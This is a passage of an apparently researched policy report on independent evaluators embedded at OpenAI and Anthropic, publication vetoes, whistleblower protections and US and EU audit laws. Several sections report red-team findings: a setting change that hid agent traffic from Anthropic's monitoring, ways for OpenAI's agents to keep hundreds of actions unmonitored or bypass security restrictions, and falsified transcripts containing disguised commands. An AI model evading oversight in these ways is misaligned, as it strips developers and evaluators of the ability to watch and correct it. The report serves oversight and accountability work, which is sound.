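Some of these rules existed by November, when OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. Under the terms for one of these assessors, Apollo Research, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,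 Apollo may say so.

The publication rule is reasonable, because it keeps rumours out of a report and exposes a refusal. The rule on approaches is much worse, because an employee who believes his managers are misleading an assessor can't say so without those managers finding out.

### The letter's requests and what followed

The letter also made three broader recommendations, with which the research leader "strongly agreed" in the memo. As Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The later record is therefore more informative than the memo's statement of agreement.

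| Request | OpenAI's reply in October | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise to embed outside auditors | It was committed to this and was finalising contracts | Agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised |
| Keep advanced models open to monitoring | This needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI | Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts at subversion |
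| Support open dialogue with outside safety researchers | Many of its researchers already work with such groups | Apollo may speak freely only to approved staff |
| Set out how employees may work with outside groups | The public reply of 9 October did not address this | Rules for the new assessments, including one on employee discussions |

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published on 22 October, describes a joint METR and Redwood exercise with access to OpenAI's code and interviews with about a dozen of its staff. The exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August, seven weeks before the dismissals, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept working with METR after them. OpenAI did still let the two groups publish the report in October.

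The evaluators were limited in what they could publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. In the Hugging Face report, they had been able to mark OpenAI's cuts.

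Better evidence came on 16 November, when OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company intends to have METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and it has a preliminary agreement for another test of its monitoring. OpenAI therefore still planned to work with METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits in a footnote that the first assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Korbak thought the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

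METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, and none of the posts it had listed by late November was about them. Confidentiality may explain this, but METR also relies on OpenAI's goodwill, which makes it a poor defender of the OpenAI employees who help it.

### Whistleblower laws leave out private evaluators

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected AI employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify, but it is less certain that Wang, a programme manager, does. Other state and federal laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing.

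| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
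| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal) | A suspected breach of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | A breach of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

None of these lists includes a private evaluator. Even an embedded evaluator with a desk and a company laptop is not a colleague under the California laws. Section 1102.5 also does not protect employees from action for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal trade secrets law shields a person from liability for the disclosure but does not forbid an employer from dismissing them.

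The AI statute's threshold is also high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks that OpenAI has given METR an incomplete set of transcripts would struggle to meet that threshold.

The three researchers' messages to Greenblatt would therefore help them very little in court, though their complaints inside the company might help more. Balesni says he discussed his monitoring proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and the Act protects warnings to people with authority over the employee if the danger is serious enough. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A lawsuit could also force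 OpenAI to hand over the records that outsiders can't see.

In November California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control", citing about 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The law protects an OpenAI safety employee who tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger behind one of those incidents. It doesn't protect her if she tells METR, even though METR is more likely to understand the technical details and may already be working in the building.

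The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a broader bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities even where nobody has broken a law, but only if they go to regulators, Congress or people inside the company. AI employees had asked for more in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to an independent expert organisation as well as to boards and regulators.

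Legislators could do this by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, provided they are bound to keep trade secrets. Developers could object that each new recipient might leak information. But METR and Apollo already handle confidential material under contract, and an employee with no safe way to reach them may go to a reporter instead.

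## Access and publication rights for evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had office space at the company and nearly the same access to its internal systems as an employee. Anthropic also gave up the right to block publication of their findings. By then, METR had been testing models for AI companies for more than three years on much weaker terms.

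### METR's early tests and reviews

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years as a researcher there, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she had also been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside. The group she founded, ARC Evals, began as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became METR in December 2023.

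METR ran informal pilot tests in 2023, and no developer had formally committed to giving it access. Some people still came to believe that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if it saw anything worrying, and METR had to correct them publicly.

By 2025 Anthropic was sharing more. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. For its review of that report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. But METR had few ways to check the answers, and acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

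In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the report by then, so METR reviewed both versions and listed the differences. It did the same in its next review, so readers can trace a single claim from the first version to the correction.

### A missing answer counted as a no

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

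Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how the company arrived at that result:

1. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.
2. Anthropic contacted those five. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.
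3. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

METR wanted the result to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and that one did not directly answer. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version judged the report as it stood. The other dropped this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim. METR published both in May and recommends that readers use the first.

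The correction didn't resolve METR's bigger objections. An employee who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw a 1% chance, so even 16 clear answers couldn't have shown that the risk was "very low". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, which could only shift the result towards less danger. METR also pointed out that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without replacing researchers completely.

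METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

Anthropic held a general veto over the review and could have stopped all this from being published, but it didn't use the veto and redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way.

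### Three weeks inside the company

The first embedded evaluation at any leading developer also took place at Anthropic that spring. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one of them. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored.

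METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only prompt the model would almost certainly have missed it.

The exercise was deep, but its findings were shared less openly. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff (METR, 2026). The public got more detailed findings in May.

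METR also ran a wider pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR said that, apart from the removals it marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Amodei's pledge and the Accenture contract

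Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay on 12 September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, which said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

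On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

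Anthropic and OpenAI privately asked for more control than their chief executives had promised they would. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report citing two unnamed people who say both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

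Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it would comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The agreement with METR followed a week later. The six researchers have company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

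CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge redactions in public | None |
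| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The first tier works partly as a trial period. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and was now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August one. Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication. It described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited rights than METR's. If these include Faculty, which Anthropic pays, then Faculty has less freedom than METR, which Anthropic does not pay.

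A redaction in the upper tiers does much less damage than a veto, because readers still learn about the problem and know that something was removed. If METR found that a new model does much of its planning without writing it down, so that monitoring misses it, METR could publish the finding. Anthropic could remove the sentences that explain the model's design, but METR could tell readers that the missing material concerned architecture and say whether it agreed with the removal.

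METR can't flag gaps in material it never sees. CNA reports that the METR team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, published earlier the same day, lists much the same categories as grounds for redaction. Both accounts could be true, since people working in an office sometimes see restricted material by accident.

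The exception for privileged information could become the widest of the three. Companies often have lawyers direct the inquiry after a serious accident, partly to keep the results confidential. If Anthropic did this routinely, METR might lose access to some of the records it most needed.

### What a publication veto hides

A veto makes even honest favourable reports less informative. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds the flaw 70% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't.

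Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the flaw, and 60 of those get a favourable report anyway. Of the 800 sound models, 760 get one. One favourable report therefore lowers the chance that a model has the flaw from 20% to about 7% (60 of 820).

Now suppose that three evaluators test each model independently and the developer lets only favourable reports appear. A flawed model gets no favourable report only if all three evaluators catch the flaw, which has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). About 131 of the 200 flawed models will therefore get at least one favourable report, as will practically all of the 800 sound ones. A reader who knows only that a favourable report exists should put the chance of a flaw at 131 out of 931, or about 14%. With ten evaluators the chance would be 19.5%, so the report would be almost useless to a reader who already knew that 20% of all the models are flawed.

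If the reader knows how many evaluators there were, she can work out most of what the veto hides. In the next table, the reader knows that three evaluators tested the model and that a missing report was unfavourable.

| Favourable reports published, out of three | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Three | 0.8% |
| Two | 26% |
| One | 94% |
| None | Over 99% |

After seeing the same single favourable report, one reader would put the risk at 14% and the other at 94%. That difference is why it mattered that Anthropic let METR announce its review while the veto still applied. If METR had then published nothing, people would have asked why. The first tier does far less harm if Anthropic names every evaluator in it at the start, as it did with SecureBio.

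In practice, a report may be missing because the evaluator ran out of time, and readers can't tell from a missing report what the flaw is. Evaluators who rely on the same records from the same developer will also tend to miss the same things, so three favourable reports are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. A developer with a right of approval may not need to block a report, since it can ask for milder wording until it is satisfied.

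Anthropic let METR's critical review appear in May, which is some evidence that it doesn't use its veto to suppress criticism. It can't be strong evidence, because the public wouldn't know about a review that Anthropic had quietly blocked.

### Why developers want some control

Developers worry more about leaks to rivals when evaluators work on site, where evaluators may overhear a conversation or notice a project unrelated to the assessment. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

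*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, the paper argues, an embedded evaluator could pose less risk of leaks than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This is a good argument where employees do have that freedom, and it suggests developers can handle most of the leak problem without controlling what evaluators conclude.

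Legal risk is harder to manage. A court can order a company to hand over what an outside investigator wrote, as a US federal court did with a security consultant's report on a breach at the bank Capital One. A developer that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence against itself that it would avoid by refusing. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, only the companies that are more cautious about safety take on this risk.

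Anthropic says it needs the right to approve reports by new evaluators because they need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but a right to comment on drafts and publish a reply would deal with those, and METR's reviews show how well comments can work. An approval right mainly adds the power to block an accurate report.

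### Who pays, and who knows whom

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". By mid-October the number had passed 200. The letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also sets three minimum conditions for evaluators:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs them;
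- they have no other significant commercial business with such a company;
- they accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

Evaluators issued the letter, so it partly describes the terms they would like to work under. The conditions are still modest. They don't rule out payment by the developer, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings.

Faculty could therefore meet the first and third conditions while being paid by Anthropic. Whether it meets the second depends on what other business Accenture does with Anthropic. Even if Accenture did only safety work for Anthropic, a planned investment of $1 billion or more would give it a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. Under a fixed fee, an evaluator earns no more for a favorable report, but it may still hope that one will help get its contract renewed.

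METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected it to cover its own costs. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work including risk assessments and incident investigations, so it can afford to do this.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions METR's independence for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule doesn't fully answer him because, as METR states it, the rule covers companies and executives, while Sacks was talking about investors and staff. A donor could hold Anthropic shares, or an evaluator could have close friends at the company, without breaking the rule. Publishing donors' and evaluators' financial interests in AI companies would deal with the financial ties. Personal ties are harder to remove, because few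 people know enough to do this work and many of them have worked together.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the idea that these ties decide its findings. METR told readers that Anthropic's main evidence on automated research was inadequate, and its researcher found holes in the company's monitoring. A sceptic can reply that METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in that review, and that people with similar backgrounds to the developer's staff may share its blind spots. METR's six researchers can't refute this by being careful. A second evaluator in the top tier, with different donors and a different outlook, would be a better test. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

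Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, is more worried about access than money. She told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". METR depends on the goodwill of Anthropic and OpenAI for its access. An outsider who disagrees with METR's findings has no comparable access and has to persuade METR or Anthropic to look again.

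### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

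METR's lone researcher found several vulnerabilities in three weeks in March. Six people working full time would put in about 390 working days each quarter, 26 times as many as that researcher did.

But finding some flaws takes far fewer people than showing that no serious ones remain. In Krell's experience, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but can say little about the rest. METR's team should therefore be able to catch Anthropic in a false or careless claim, but it can't vouch for the company as a whole. Its reports will be most useful if they list the systems nobody examined. Randomly choosing some of the systems to examine would also make it harder for Anthropic to guess where METR will look.

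Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities. His industry would benefit from more auditing, but he is right that a team of fixed size will cover a shrinking share of the work if Anthropic's agents keep producing more of it.

### OpenAI's pilots and the other developers

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's agent monitoring in the summer. The two were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and found that OpenAI's coding agents could potentially get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times.

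The four assessors that OpenAI announced in November have different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | Staff on site for six weeks |
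| METR | Assess alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and assess its monitoring | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help find and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

Apollo Research's assignment covers training, testing and internal use, so it may be able to tell where an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* told the public beforehand what Transluce would assess, what it expected to publish and under what conditions its staff would work. After either announcement, people would notice if the evaluator published nothing and did not explain why.

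ITPro reports that OpenAI gives assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff "based on what each evaluation needs". Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the pilots even though they fall short of Altman's pledge, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them. OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which it and five other companies had signed in September.

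Elsewhere, Elon Musk of xAI and Nadella had backed the idea in general terms. Google and Meta had already shown METR internal models in the spring pilot. Both signed the accord, as did xAI, but it is one page long and doesn't specify how independent reviews should work.

### Both arrangements against an outside standard

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* appeared in September, before either developer had announced its terms with METR. Its recommendations are useful for judging the deals because they were not written to fit them.

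| Recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of employees who do similar work | Close, apart from the three excluded categories | Depends on the task |
| Continuous assessment | Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks |
| Detailed public reports at least every quarter | METR may publish without approval. It reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report in October and November | Public reports are to follow from each project |
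| Narrow redactions that the evaluator can flag | Yes, and METR may also dispute them | OpenAI redacts confidential information, and said in October that evaluators can disclose major redactions |

Anthropic does better on access and duration, and its written terms on redaction at least meet the paper's standard. Duration matters because a developer can change its systems the week after a short assessment ends. A permanent team could have checked the repairs that METR and Redwood had to take on trust at OpenAI.

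The paper also recommends that a senior employee be accountable for the developer's response to each report, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. At Anthropic, that body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. CNA's account of the METR agreement mentions no such procedure, though OpenAI's protocol covers oversight and dispute resolution. Without a way to reach the people who run the company, an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can only complain to the managers who may have caused it or publish it, which is a poor choice while attackers could still exploit it.

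The paper suggests exit clauses, which could let a developer limit damage to its reputation by withdrawing from an assessment before the findings appear. Such clauses would undo much of what else the paper suggests. A company that had promised never to veto a report could cancel the assessment a week before publication, and readers would be back to a 14% risk when they thought it was 7%. If developers insist on an exit clause, evaluators should at least keep the right to announce that an assessment had begun and that the developer ended it.

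## Laws that decide who may audit AI developers

Anthropic invited METR to work inside the company, and OpenAI invited its four assessors. Either company could decide not to repeat the invitation. In 2026 several US states passed laws on outside audits, which could make such checks less dependent on developers' goodwill. Some of these laws rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against safety criteria.

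According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois has the only AI law in the US so far that requires developers to undergo a third-party audit. California and Connecticut will decide who counts as a qualified auditor but won't require anyone to hire one. In the European Union, officials can now evaluate a model themselves.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, every "large frontier developer" must hire an outside auditor once a year. The terms below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the signed law. The bill covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

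Each developer writes its own safety framework explaining how it will identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards".

This limits what a good result means. If a framework promises a staff survey about a model's abilities, the auditor could confirm that the survey took place without asking whether it was good evidence, so METR's main objection to Anthropic's staff survey might never come up. However, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so a thorough auditor could find problems other than broken promises.

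The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. This last rule would stop Meta from hiring Scale AI, in which it is a large shareholder. It wouldn't clearly stop OpenAI from hiring Scale AI, because it doesn't mention auditors that a developer's rival partly owns.

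An auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Wilson Sonsini describes similar terms in the signed law. However, the audit provisions do not name anyone to settle disagreements about what is necessary. An auditor can describe in its report what it reviewed, but if the developer dislikes its complaints, it can hire a different auditor the next year.

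The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why. That is more than the public got from OpenAI's monitoring review in October, when the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep a copy while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

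### California's two laws and Connecticut's pilot

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which creates an official IVO designation, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. The table compares them with the Illinois law, using the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
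|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit? | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody. The law regulates auditors who check compliance with state law |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody. The developer chooses | The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The same agency registers auditors but doesn't endorse them |
| What access does the auditor get? | All reasonably necessary materials | No guarantee | No guarantee, but the report must list important gaps |
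| Who pays? | The developer | The assessed company may pay market rates | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for IVOs. The law doesn't require publication of findings | Details about the auditor. The audit report goes to the audited company |
| How can someone dispute a finding? | The audit provisions contain no procedure | No procedure for findings. The agency will write rules for suspending IVOs | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the auditor can contest removal |

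The agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given a larger role to a new AI standards and safety commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission. The committee's document also lists Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, but not conclusive proof. However, a company that mainly wants protection in court has little reason to pick the strictest auditor.

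From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells covered audits to register. Applicants pay a fee, list their certifications and describe their methods, but they don't have to pass an exam. The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work or audit a company that employed them on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

Lawmakers weakened one of these rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the company days after signing a favourable report.

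Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and a policy institute will evaluate the results. Fathom describes the scheme as voluntary and says the IVOs will apply safety standards set by the state.

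The law itself gives the IVOs a larger part in setting those standards. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the state can reject a weak proposal. This could be a good way to try several methods, as long as the state publishes enough about the five programmes for people to compare them.

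### The European Union can test a model itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A developer can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

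The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They match the three terms to their own access levels:

- AL1, with black-box access, corresponds to best practice and might suit a minor update.
- AL2, with grey-box access, corresponds to the state of the art and might suit a model with a large jump in ability.
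- AL3, with white-box access, corresponds to more innovative processes and might suit a step-change in ability or a release that depends on the results.

This reading is sensible but not binding. A developer could argue that black-box access is appropriate for every release until the European Commission disagrees.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's information is insufficient. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. UK AISI and its American counterpart have no such powers and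 depend on voluntary agreements.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to. Researchers outside the panel can offer its members evidence but can't send an alert.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has two proposals for national IVOs, and neither was law as of October 2026. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, summarise both:

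- **The FRONTIER AI Act**, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs.
- **The Great American AI Act** was a discussion draft, which two members of the House released in June. CAISI would license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

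If Congress adopted the draft, the resulting law could displace the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one. The engrossed Illinois bill instead lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a small evaluator might hesitate to criticise a company that can afford years of litigation. But the protection would cover a careless auditor, even when people relied on its report and suffered harm.

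The six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation that "risks cheapening IVOs".

### Who writes the standards

Auditors need standards to judge a developer's conduct against. The engrossed Illinois bill refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 refers to widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist. Frontier AI still has few such standards, so whoever writes them will decide much of what an audit can find.

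California's working groups on IVO standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society groups are among those the agency consults "as appropriate", but they are not guaranteed a place in the working groups. The engineers know how the systems work, and competing companies should notice if a rule favours one of them. But all the companies would benefit from an audit that is quick and easy to pass.

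The FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, and have its parent department license the evaluators. This would give a small institute a lot of work and concentrate authority in one department. Kalkar and colleagues instead want different bodies to write the rules, apply them and check the evaluators.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards for the AI Act. National standards organisations send experts and vote, while European consumer and labour groups can take part but not vote. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The bodies began with high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists.

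The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit how an organisation manages its AI. Meeting it could show that an auditor is careful, but not that the auditor's test for deception in a model works. Kalkar and colleagues want separate institutions to validate such tests, and evaluators to say when no reliable method exists.

### A fund that hires the evaluators

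The Illinois law allows a developer to look for a lenient auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay a fee into a common fund instead. Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a separately governed administrator would choose among the qualified ones. The company could object only by showing that the chosen evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications.

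Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for retests and second opinions, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Another part would support training and new evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in this, since Chowdhury's company, Humane Intelligence, could receive work from such a fund. They also don't estimate what the system would cost. Their case for making it compulsory is still strong, as one of their examples shows. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta doesn't control the trust's day-to-day payments, but the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta adds money.

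### How a disputed finding would move through the system

The dispute over OpenAI's falsified transcripts shows how the proposal might work. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts with disguised commands or results, while OpenAI denied that this had affected its monitors' logs. Suppose that an IVO had the job of settling the question, and that the results below are invented:

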